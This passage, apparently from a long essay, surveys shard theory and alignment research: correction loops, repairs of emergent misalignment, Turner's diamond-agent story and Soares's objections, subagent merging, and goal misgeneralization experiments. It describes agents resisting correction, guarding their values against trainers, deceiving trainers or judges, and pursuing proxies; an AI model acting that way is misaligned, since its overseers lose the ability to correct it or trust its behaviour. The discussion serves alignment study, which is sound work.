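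A shard economy might have no top-level process that sets one goal for the whole system. If several shards use the same planner in different contexts, each supplies its own goal, and designers would have to find and change each goal separately. Researchers have redirected a small maze-solving network by editing its internal activity, but such an edit can work without a single goal that controls everything else.

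Wentworth himself didn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thought designers would probably have to retarget the search regularly during training, even while it was only partly formed. In that case, people are part of the loop, and the result depends on how well they correct the system each time.

### A simple model of drift and correction

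The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let e be the distance between the agent's behaviour and the target. At each step, changes in the agent or its surroundings add a drift d. The loop removes a fraction k of the error it measures, but its measure has a bias b, so it reads zero when the true error is b:

e(t+1) = e(t) + d − k(e(t) − b)

The error settles where drift and correction cancel, that is, where d = k(e − b). This gives

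e = b + d/k

With d = 0.02, k = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the error settles at 0.25. If an agent starts exactly on target, its error reaches about 0.16 after ten steps and 0.22 after twenty. Stronger correction changes the result as follows.

| Correction strength k | True error | Error according to the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

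Stronger correction shrinks d/k but leaves b unchanged. From the first row to the last, the error the loop measures falls tenfold, while the true error falls by less than three quarters. At k = 1, the loop doesn't measure most of the remaining error. Raising k further makes the loop overshoot, and when k is above 2, the swings grow without limit.

Poor detection acts like weak correction. If the loop in the first row detects a problem only a quarter of the time, its average strength is 0.025 and the average error settles at 0.85.

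The model treats b as a constant, but strong correction can make the measure worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses attempts to suppress a bad trait in language models by penalizing internal signs of it during training. One penalty stopped working by the second pass through the training data. Another failed because training produced a new internal representation of the trait that the penalty didn't cover. The paper's own method, which removes the relevant directions of internal activity, still worked after a second pass.

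Suppose the bias in the illustration grows with the correction strength k, as 0.05 + 0.2k. The error is then lowest, at about 0.18, when k is roughly 0.3, and it rises to 0.27 when k is 0.1 or 1. Once k reaches about 0.3, a better measure would help more than a stronger correction.

### A repair that took 35 small updates

Changing the heuristics can be surprisingly easy. Evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on narrow bad examples makes it misbehave in unrelated areas. For instance, a model trained to give bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to reverse the effect. They took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on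 correct answers.

After 35 updates, each on four examples of secure code, the misalignment rate was 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. After the same number of updates on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the rate was 0.5 per cent. The test used 44 prompts, and another model graded the answers.

The repair was less complete on other measures. The rate of every misbehaviour in a broader set fell, but some rates were still above their original levels after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in an unrelated area mainly suppresses the spread of the bad behaviour, while training in the original area does more to reverse the behaviour itself.

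Later work found that the repair doesn't depend much on the choice of examples. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarizing. They misaligned open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of the 12 combinations, retrained them on good examples from each, and tested them on 240 prompts across 29 subjects. Most of the retraining brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it.

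The ease of the repair suggests that much of the original good behaviour was still available inside the damaged models. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* supports this. Some internal features had become less active in the misaligned models, and researchers could re-align the models by reactivating those features.

However, Wang and colleagues carried out most of the loop's steps themselves. They already knew what the misbehaviour looked like, and they had prompts that brought it out, a grader that recognized it and a supply of correct answers. The model had also only recently begun to misbehave. The experiment therefore tested how well correction works under favourable conditions. It didn't test whether an agent would notice that its own habits had drifted off target, or whether so little training would remove a wrong goal that had formed over a long training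 run and never shown up in tests. Wang and colleagues say their result covers only this type of misalignment.

They found that a feature inside the network that is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad. At that level, the behavioural test still showed no misalignment. Monitoring a network's internals can therefore give an earlier warning than asking it questions, at least when researchers have already identified the right feature from models known to be misaligned.

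The behavioural test can also miss misalignment that remains after a repair. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, many more than Wang and colleagues had used. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the insecure-code training, it gave misaligned answers about ten times as often. The rate was still only 0.41 per cent, or roughly ten answers in 2,400, compared with none from the original model. But a developer who relied on the standard questions would have thought the repair was complete.

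### What keeps the loop aimed

A loop can correct an agent only toward its own standard, which may be wrong or may drift. A second loop could check the first, but it would need a standard too. In the illustration, suppose the first loop's bias drifts by d₂ per step, and a second loop with strength k₂ and bias b₂ corrects it. The first bias then settles at b₂ + d₂/k₂, and the agent's error at

e = b₂ + d₂/k₂ + d/k

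A third loop would replace b₂ with two more terms of the same kind. Each extra loop helps only if it makes the standard below it more accurate, and nothing checks the last loop.

An experiment by Askin and colleagues shows that a corrector can pass on its own faults. A misaligned teacher model trained a student on harmless prompts. The student wrote all the answers, and the teacher only scored the words the student had chosen. The student still became misaligned, more so than when it trained on answers the teacher had written. But an aligned teacher could restore a misaligned student.

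Each design stops the regress in a different place. In gwern's account, it stops at outcomes, such as wins or bankruptcies, which no internal measure can hide forever. But outcomes arrive slowly, and a solvent company may still be doing something nobody wanted. In the brain, it stops at inborn circuits that stay much the same through life but detect only crude signs of what matters. When people edit an agent, it stops with those people, who can revise their standards but can't examine everything the agent does.

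In a wrapper-mind, the regress would end at the agent's fixed top-level goal. Any error in that goal would be permanent, and the agent would have a reason to resist outside correction. In a shard economy without such a goal, the standard would have to come from the shards, and the reinforcement that changes the agent's other habits could change that standard too.

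## Whether a value taught as a shard would last

If no fixed goal governs an agent, designers who want to keep it on target have to teach it a shard that survives both further training and the agent's own growing intelligence. In a 2022 instalment of the *Shard Theory* series, Alex Turner described how this might happen through a story about an AI that learns to care about diamonds. Diamonds are much simpler than human values, and people can more easily agree on what counts as one. Turner's aim in the story is an agent that ends up making a great many diamonds, even if it also has other values or kills everyone. Turner admits to making up many of the details and expects some of them to be wrong.

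### The diamond shard comes first

A large network first learns to predict images, text and other data, which gives it concepts, presumably including "diamond". It then learns to control a robot body by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk toward diamonds because they want them. Reinforcement learning begins only after these two stages, with a reward whenever the robot approaches a diamond.

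Turner expects a diamond shard to form quickly, because an update only has to connect an existing concept to existing movements, which is a smaller change than building a new concept. The trainers vary the scene so that the robot doesn't learn a rule like "approach shiny things" instead. It gets positive reward for approaching a diamond and negative reward for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 such trials.

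The timing matters because a more sophisticated agent that cared about shiny objects and understood its training might avoid sapphires just to stop the trainers from changing its values. Turner assumes that an agent at this early stage can't link its thoughts over long periods and knows nothing about the training process. In that case, a penalty for approaching a sapphire would actually weaken its tendency to do so.

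The tasks get harder after that, from winning at chess to solving mazes in the real world, but every one ends with a diamond and a reward, so training reinforces the diamond shard every time and a chess habit only when the agent plays chess. If there were 100 equally common kinds of task, the diamond shard would contribute to 100 times as many rewarded episodes as a habit that helps with only one. The trainers also offer gambles, in which they penalize the agent for taking two guaranteed diamonds and reward it for taking a 50 per cent chance of five, which is worth 2.5 diamonds on average. This should make it care about how many diamonds it gets as well as being near one.

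The same arithmetic favours anything else the tasks have in common, including reward. Turner expected a reward shard to form too, but to stay weak because the agent would learn about reward only after the diamond shard had formed. Turner has since withdrawn that argument about timing. A pretrained network might already have learned about reward and training from its pretraining text, in which case it could cheat from the start.

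### Why the agent would protect it

An agent that learns to predict its future observations also has to predict its own behaviour. Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they imagine walking past the bag on the way out but forget this habit, they will wrongly predict that they leave without eating. An agent that keeps improving its predictions should therefore learn what its shards do and how rewards change them.

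The agent can then take those changes into account. If a plan would make it care less about diamonds, it can predict that the plan will lead to fewer diamonds, and its diamond shard will weigh against the plan. Turner suggests that the agent might restore an earlier copy of itself if its values shifted, limit how strongly its other shards can activate, or test an update on a copy before accepting it. It would have an easier job than human designers, since it could inspect and edit its own network and build successors from modified versions of itself.

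Turner expects the agent to eventually reach a compromise among its shards by rewriting itself until it has a single, stable utility function, in which diamonds count for a lot. Suppose one part of the diamond shard makes the agent go and look at some nearby diamonds, so it misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It could have acquired those first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Avoiding mistakes like this would serve both parts of the shard, which gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself.

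In another essay in the series, Turner explains how a value might be lost through value drift, which he defines as a large change, caused by reinforcement, in the balance of power among the shards active in everyday situations. Cocaine causes such drift suddenly, because its huge reward builds a strong shard that activates in almost every situation.

Values can also change gradually. In one example Alice, an atheist, starts dating Rick, who is religious, and develops shards for making Rick happy. These shards incline her to go to church with him. Converting for his sake would conflict with her other values, so she finds more acceptable reasons for going, such as respect. Rewarding experiences at church then build a religious shard, and she converts.

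A commenter asked how Alice's shards concerned with Rick could hide where this was leading if all her shards share one world model. Turner guessed that some planning is unconscious and that not every shard has access to the resulting predictions. Another commenter thought no hiding was necessary, because Alice never considers the whole plan, only small pieces that her present values accept.

The second account is worse for the diamond plan. An agent that rejects any plan it expects to change its values could still accept a long series of steps whose combined effect it doesn't foresee. If each of 100 steps reduced the diamond shard's remaining influence by 1 per cent, only about 37 per cent of its original influence would be left.

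Turner also describes a way to resist drift. In his example, a kidnapper stimulates a victim's reward circuits to turn them into an addict. Credit assignment depends on what the brain is doing when the reward arrives, regardless of what actually caused the reward. If the victim could vividly imagine saving a puppy at that moment, the reward would strengthen their altruism. Turner doubts that people can do this but thinks an AI could build exceptions into its own updates.

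Imagination alone wouldn't protect a network trained with REINFORCE, because the update makes the action the agent took more likely in the situation it observed, whatever else it was computing. One commenter noted that this defense works only against rare and predictable rewards, since an agent that constantly pretends to be somewhere else is useless. It also gives no protection when an agent's concepts change or when it builds a successor.

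### Soares's objections

Nate Soares replied soon afterwards in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He doubted that the plan would produce an intelligent agent. He argued that training only on diamonds would produce a simple robot that steers toward them, and that adding tasks that require thinking would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that the curriculum does require thinking, since the agent has to win at chess and solve mazes, and that it's fine if the agent also comes to value understanding the world. That addresses the doubt about intelligence, but the extra values matter later, when the agent decides which values to keep.

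Soares also expected the agent to pick up many goals that only resemble the intended one, such as being near diamonds, having glittering things, or having stones cut in a certain style. Turner agreed that this was one of the main ways the plan could fail, but asked why the agent would not have the diamond goal as well. He hoped that simple measures like the sapphire trials would be enough.

The trainers' mistakes make this harder. A commenter on the original plan pointed out that people make predictable errors when they decide what to reward, and that a shard that fits those errors will match the rewards better than one that fits diamonds. In an earlier experiment, an AI that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball, so that it appeared to the human judges to have grasped it.

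How much mistaken rewards matter depends on how a shard's influence grows. Suppose the trainers reward the robot 1,000 times, and 20 of those rewards are mistakenly given for approaching clear glass. A shard for "diamonds or clear glass" fits all 1,000 rewards, and a diamond shard fits 980. If influence is proportional to the number of rewards a shard fits, the diamond shard ends up only 2 per cent weaker. But if each extra reward a shard fits doubles its influence relative to the other, the wrong shard ends up 2²⁰ (about a million) times stronger. The commenter expected something like the exponential case, while Turner had assumed that small errors would do little damage. Neither offered measurements. Quintin Pope expected the agent to learn both shards, along with many others, and so to prefer some kinds of diamond to others.

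Soares's main objection is that the agent's values could change when it reflects on them. Most people could not bring themselves to kill 100,000 people one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about people far away or less about people nearby. People don't always side with their stronger feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide on reflection that the unease was right. Soares saw nothing in Turner's plan that would make the agent settle on diamonds. He expected the agent to fill the universe with something that satisfied its various proxies but wasn't diamond.

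Turner replied that a strong diamond shard would oppose any such outcome, because the agent would predict that the outcome contains few diamonds. This works only if the shard is strong and active when the agent decides, and if the agent's concept of a diamond is still intact. Turner accepted the first condition and had already listed the second as an open problem. For example, an agent that thinks it is a robot and then discovers that it is running on a server farm may no longer know what "near a diamond" means. One participant suggested treating reflection as another training context and rewarding the agent when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. That might help, but an agent able to reflect on its values may also be able to tell its trainers what they want to hear.

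*Shard theory alignment requires magic* identifies timing as the unsolved problem. The right shards have to form before the agent can lock in its values, and the essay calls it doubtful that anyone can learn how to arrange this in time. *Value drift threat models* argues that people wouldn't be safe even if one of an agent's thousand shards happened to match human interests exactly. The shards developed together in an agent that once optimized some benchmark, so they must interact in a way that served that benchmark.

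People who discussed Soares's post also considered human reproduction as a precedent. One participant pointed out that humans have acquired curiosity, sexual desire and many other drives, but still have children. Another answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and that fertility below replacement eventually leads to no descendants. The first replied that some people with access to contraception and education still choose to have large families. A value can apparently survive in part of a population, which is somewhat reassuring for a plan with many separate agents, but much less so for a plan that relies on one.

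Finally, Soares said that Turner was solving an easier problem. The original challenge was to build an AI that definitely optimizes for one simple thing, as a test of whether anyone knows how to aim a mind at a target. Turner thought this was the wrong challenge. He compared his plan to advising someone to use deep learning for computer vision, which was good advice even though nobody could say how the resulting networks would work. But engineers confirmed that advice by testing networks and trying again when they failed. The most important test of the diamond plan would come when the agent was already powerful enough to resist correction.

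### Values that don't have to be exact

Soares's worry about proxies depends on the assumption that a slightly wrong value leads to a very wrong outcome. Turner disputes this with the example of a person who values candy. That value consists of thousands of small rules, such as "if hungry and candy is available, plan to get some" and "on hearing the word 'candy' when hungry, salivate". If the rule about salivating disappeared, the person would still value candy. Similarly, one student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, but both will probably do well at school.

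On this view, a value influences which plans the agent thinks of and chooses, rather than being a score the agent tries to maximize. Turner imagines a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. If he cares about her judgment, he benefits from any plan that fools her. To be safe, she would have to correctly judge every plan he could think of, including the most deceptive. If he cares about hard work itself, he has no reason to look for plans that fool her.

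The mother's difficulty is an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. When someone picks the plan with the highest estimated value, they tend to pick one they have overestimated. If all the plans are equally good and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of five plans is overrated by about 1.2 on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. Turner argues that a reflective agent would limit this problem because it cares about the result. Suppose a flaw in an agent's diamond concept makes the concept respond strongly to diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. An agent that knew about the flaw would predict that growing bacteria produces no diamonds, so it wouldn't pursue that plan.

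Other alignment researchers doubted that the distinction is so clear. Turner had sketched a program for such an agent. It starts with a plan to do nothing, tries five changes at a time, and keeps a change if the diamond shard rates its predicted results more highly. One commenter said this looked like an ordinary program for maximizing a score. Turner compared it to gradient descent, which reduces a network's errors step by step without searching for the lowest possible error, but admitted to having no satisfactory definition of the difference. The program's behaviour probably depends on how long it runs, because it has far more opportunity to exploit its own errors after a million changes than after five.

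Another commenter asked how an agent can tell careful thought from self-deception. Someone who gives to charity may stop thinking because they worry that more thinking will lead them to waste their life on philosophy. They might be avoiding either a trap or a correct argument.

Even an agent that never fools itself may behave badly in a new situation. One critic accepted that the proposal might avoid the optimizer's curse but doubted that small changes in a shard always cause small changes in behaviour. If the candy shard became a little stronger, a plan to kill everyone and take their candy might suddenly outweigh the alternatives. A shard for valuing humans might also leave open whether keeping people in comas protects them, or whether uploading a mind to a computer kills the person. Turner agreed about sudden changes and called them a "key source of danger". He added that many other changes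 to a shard would do no harm, and that researchers should learn to tell the harmful changes from the harmless ones.

The candy example therefore supports only the claim that many small errors do no damage in familiar situations, where other rules compensate for a missing one. In unfamiliar situations, the rules may all fail together because the same training produced them.

### When the agent examines its values

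In Turner's account, the agent ends up acting on one utility function, so Turner and Thane Ruthenis disagree less about the outcome than it seems from their essays. They differ mainly on how much of the original shards would survive.

Ruthenis discussed this in the comments on Turner's essay, using the example of the boy who values hard work. A pandemic closes the boy's school, and he goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. His lectures are now recordings that he can put off indefinitely. If his working habits depend on classrooms and friends, he will get nothing done until new rewards retrain him. But he can notice that he values hard work, make it an explicit goal, and anticipate distractions. Ruthenis thinks mature agents work like this, and that value compilation eventually combines such goals into one.

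The commenter who replied agreed that people do such things but thought that shards were still responsible, because only a learned influence on the boy's decisions could make him adopt the goal and keep it in mind. The commenter also denied that there is a separate planner. In the commenter's view, planning happens when shards act repeatedly on their own output, much as a language model writes a long answer by rereading what it has written so far.

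Ruthenis and a commenter discussed the example of a man who is afraid of spiders and accepts a bet to sleep in an abandoned house. If he never imagines the spiders, his fear doesn't stop him. Ruthenis pointed out that a man who knew he disliked spiders could check every plan for them. The commenter agreed, but said that finding spiders in the plan would make no difference unless the old fear made him care about the result. Both points are right. An explicit goal can apply in situations the original shard wouldn't recognize, but some shard still has to motivate him to act on it.

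Ruthenis and the commenter disagree more sharply about ideologies. Ruthenis imagined a kind person with shards for not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend, who sums these up as utilitarianism and then commits atrocities for the greater good. The commenter asked how many children with such values grow up to abandon them, and guessed that very few do, even among people who like philosophy. In the commenter's view, many people adopt utilitarianism "as attire" but make nearly all their decisions as before, and would be anxious at the thought of losing their other values. Ruthenis replied that some people do act on their abstract conclusions and that a superintelligence would too.

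Everyday experience supports the commenter's view, but only for minds that find it hard to change themselves. An AI that could edit its own network might remove an old habit quickly. But its current shards would have to favour the edit, and the commenter saw little reason why they would. Someone who values time with their family doesn't first spend years working out a precise formula for family time. And if an AI needs a successor, it can copy itself exactly, which is safer than building a new mind around a formula that might be wrong.

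One of Lawrence Chan's nine theses was that shards that plan ahead will take control. An example from Turner illustrates how. A man is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this about himself, the values active elsewhere can keep him away from the house. The shard behind the abuse can't affect that decision, because it is active only once he is there.

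This could work against the designers. A participant in the discussion of Soares's post expected the final utility function to reflect mainly the one or few shards most closely tied to the agent's planning, such as a shard for doing science or for seeking power. The other shards would be like a craving for ice cream, which a person plans around but doesn't regard as a moral principle. In Turner's story, the agent has a strong power-seeking shard that is active in most situations, so the diamond shard would have a serious competitor.

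In 2026, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reopened the question on LessWrong. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers an imperfect view of how they decide. One participant thought shard theory described animals and current language models fairly well, but expected more intelligent and reflective systems to become maximizers or to pursue reward. Another had long objected that a more agentic shard would eventually take over, then noticed that Chan lists this as one of the theory's own claims and wondered whether the theory was meant to describe only an intermediate stage. The confusion is understandable, given how Turner's story ends. Nobody cited an actual chain of thought, so the discussion added little evidence to the arguments of 2022.

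### Whether a coalition has to merge

Decision theory offers a more precise way to ask whether shards must combine into one goal. An agent has complete preferences if, for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences can't rank some pairs, even when a small bonus is added to one of the outcomes. Standard decision theory counts such agents as irrational. But Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that incomplete preferences are very common in ordinary life, and they think the theory should change to accommodate them.

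John Wentworth argued in 2019 that any consistent set of incomplete preferences can be represented as a committee whose members each have a utility function and veto any change that would make them worse off. The committee can't be exploited, because it never accepts a series of trades that leaves it worse off, but no single utility function describes it. Wentworth's main example was financial markets. A shard economy might be another, in which case it could remain a coalition indefinitely.

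Nate Soares persuaded John Wentworth that this was wrong, and Wentworth and David Lorell explained the correction in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine sharing a pizza. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John gives mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. They are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Someone then offers to swap mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni. Their average utilities are as follows.

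| What they agree to accept | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Neither offer | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only anchovy in place of mushroom | 3 | 1 |
| Only pepperoni in place of anchovy | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both offers | 2.5 | 2 |

If each can veto an offer, John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni, so they accept neither. Each would do better if they agreed beforehand to accept both offers. If one offer is much more common than the other, they can keep the deal fair by using a random number to decide whether each veto applies. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee has a reason to keep making such deals until it acts like a single utility maximizer.

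They present this as an intuitive argument and say it could fail if the members have different beliefs about which offers will come, if they can't bind themselves, or if bargaining breaks down. Commenters added that making deals may itself use up resources. One described a man who has no preference now about which children he will have. By his present preferences, he would gain from agreeing in advance to swap his future children for different ones in return for a reward. Once he has the children, he would refuse. It's not obvious that he should bind himself now to collect the reward.

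Elliott Thornley reached a different conclusion, arguing in 2023 that no theorem shows that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid exploitation. In the usual argument, an agent can't rank A against B, so it may swap A for B. It also can't rank B against A minus a dollar, so it may then swap B for that and end up a dollar poorer. But the agent can avoid the loss by remembering what it has given up and never accepting anything worse. Sami Petersen formalized this kind of rule and showed that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every plan that is worse than another available plan, however long or complicated its series of choices is. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, in the hope that they will remain useful but not resist being switched off. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, an agent like that might later remove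 the safeguard by completing its preferences.

The pizza example shows how the two positions are compatible. An agent that follows a rule like Petersen's compares whole plans. It won't refuse both offers, because accepting both is better for David and for John, but it can choose any of the other three plans without ranking them. An agent that maximizes a single weighted combination of the two utilities could also choose any of those three, depending on the weights. With equal weights it would accept both offers, and if David counted three times as much as John, it would accept only the anchovy.

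The pressure to merge appears when there are several choices. Suppose the agent favours David one night and accepts only the anchovy, and the next night favours John and accepts only the pepperoni. David's total is 4.5 and John's is 3.5. Accepting both offers on both nights would have given them 5 and 4. An agent that foresees all its choices can avoid this waste by using the same weights throughout, and it will look like a maximizer even if it picked the weights arbitrarily. It can't plan this way if it doesn't foresee the second night. Pope's point that no agent can predict every context it will meet therefore limits how far the merger can go, although a more capable agent could take it further.

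These results also assume more about the members than shard theory does. John and David are always present, have fixed utilities and can veto any change. Turner doesn't expect each shard to have a veto, and a shard has no influence when the context doesn't activate it. A diamond shard that training reinforced in every task would probably be active when the agent settled on its weights, but a concern for people that formed mostly in face-to-face meetings might be inactive if the agent chose them while planning alone.

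## Experiments on varied training in game-playing agents

Ruthenis and his critics disagreed about how far varied training moves an agent's goal toward the intended one, and neither side had measurements. Simple video games can provide some, because researchers can generate as many levels as they like, control how often a proxy fails to lead to the goal, and watch where the agent goes when the proxy fails.

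### The moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments of this kind. Their best-known one uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right end. Then they put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

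An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so a raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment. The trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Moving it in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. This is the effect Ruthenis predicted.

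The original 100,000 levels already varied in layout and obstacles, which is how the agents became so skilful. That variety didn't teach them to seek the coin, because the coin was always at the end wall. Variety improves the goal that agents learn only if it separates the intended goal from the proxy, and in this experiment people who already knew about the proxy arranged that separation.

How much a target's position must vary in training before an agent learns to pursue it depends on the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues varied the coin's position within only the last fifth of each CoinRun level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always somewhere in a region around the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region, the mouse did better on fully random mazes,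 but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

A coin-seeking agent and a right-running one both look purposeful. To distinguish pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues proposed a definition based on whether an agent's path is better explained by a model that pursues some reward or by one that follows a fixed table of responses. In a test on constructed paths, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path to the goal's old location and 0.07 for a mostly random walk. The definition depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't reveal whether the agent represents a goal.

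### An actor and a critic with different proxies

The network in each CoinRun agent includes an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found them much higher near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible.

When the end wall was made permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases and kept moving right. The agent had therefore learned two proxies for the coin. The actor's was running right, and the critic's was being next to the wall. An internal routine that used the critic to correct the actor would have brought the agent back to the wall. A re-aiming loop that relies on the agent's own learned values can inherit this kind of mistake.

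Another of their games shows how a means can turn into a goal. The agent needs a key to open each chest and earns a reward for each one it opens. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Shard theory predicts a key-collecting habit like this, since picking up keys preceded so many rewards.

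### Why training can ignore a rare failure

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why a few awkward levels may not always be enough to teach an agent the true goal, despite the 2 per cent result. In the paper, a level is distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the true goal. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere does as well as possible on the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum. If it can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, the proxy-seeking agent is an acceptable result.

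This theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive. To find out when it does, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on three maze games with different values of α.

| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
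| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents remained competent and pursued the proxy. How much variety an agent needs depends on how easily the network can learn the proxy. In the dish game, the network received the dish's position in six input channels and the cheese's in one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When each had one channel, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare.

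Training for longer helped a little. In the dish game with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of these levels, even 1.5 billion steps didn't close the gap. This counts somewhat against the argument that imperfect training approximates perfect training. It may do so eventually, but these agents became good at mazes long before that point.

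### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to change which levels the agent sees. An agent's regret on a level is the difference between the best return anyone could get there and the return the agent gets:

regret(π, level) = max over all policies π′ of V(π′, level) − V(π, level)

A second process, the adversary, searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the agent's own. If a corner-seeking mouse fails completely on 1 per cent of levels, its average loss under ordinary sampling is about 0.01. If the adversary supplies only those levels, the average loss rises to 1, so corner-seeking is no longer nearly optimal.

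The second theorem guarantees that if training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return will be within ε of the best possible on any mix of levels from the same collection. This includes a mix in which the proxy always fails. The guarantee weakens gradually if the adversary is imperfect. It also requires that the distinguishing levels are available for training and that the reward is correct in them. For example, the adversary can't find a building with a mailroom halfway along the corridor if the company's simulator can't produce one.

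This training loop searches for situations where the proxy fails, whereas the delivery company in the earlier example waited for a tenant to complain. The regret estimate measures how far the agent falls short of the best achievable return, and gradient updates then change the agent, without anyone having to identify the proxy in advance.

Using the best achievable return as the standard matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that picked the levels with the lowest scores, and the agents learned almost nothing. For most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the levels this adversary stored were impossible, because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese.

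In practice, the adversary stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and replays them. A more flexible version also makes small random edits to stored levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed 10 per cent. The best combination, which used edits and calculated the best possible return exactly, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 per cent. It worked even when the original levels included no distinguishing ones, if the researchers had designed the edits to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests.

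Calculating the best possible return exactly is practical only in small mazes. A more realistic version estimates it from the highest score any earlier attempt achieved on the level. If the agent has never done well on a level, the estimated regret is low and the adversary moves on to other levels. In Keys and Chests, where good scores rarely happen by chance on levels with few chests, the editing method with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The exploration objection applies here too, because the training loop can miss a failure until the agent has succeeded once by accident. Some agents also failed when the cheese was in certain positions, although they did well when it was elsewhere.

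### From the corner to the cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, followed what happens during training in a simpler version of the corner game, an open 11 × 11 grid without inner walls. In their main example, the cheese is in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random square in the rest. The agents, which trained with REINFORCE, typically went through three stages:

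1. The mouse moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the corner and passes through the cheese if that is on the way.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

Each stage lasted a long time, and the change to the next was quick. At each change, the regret fell and the local learning coefficient, an estimate of the policy's complexity, rose. The coefficient measures how tightly the network's parameters have to be set for the policy to keep working. Across 25 agents, it averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

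Elliott and colleagues explain the order with a result from Bayesian statistics that they extend to reinforcement learning. An idealized learner that has seen n episodes favours the policy with the lowest value of

n × regret + λ × log n

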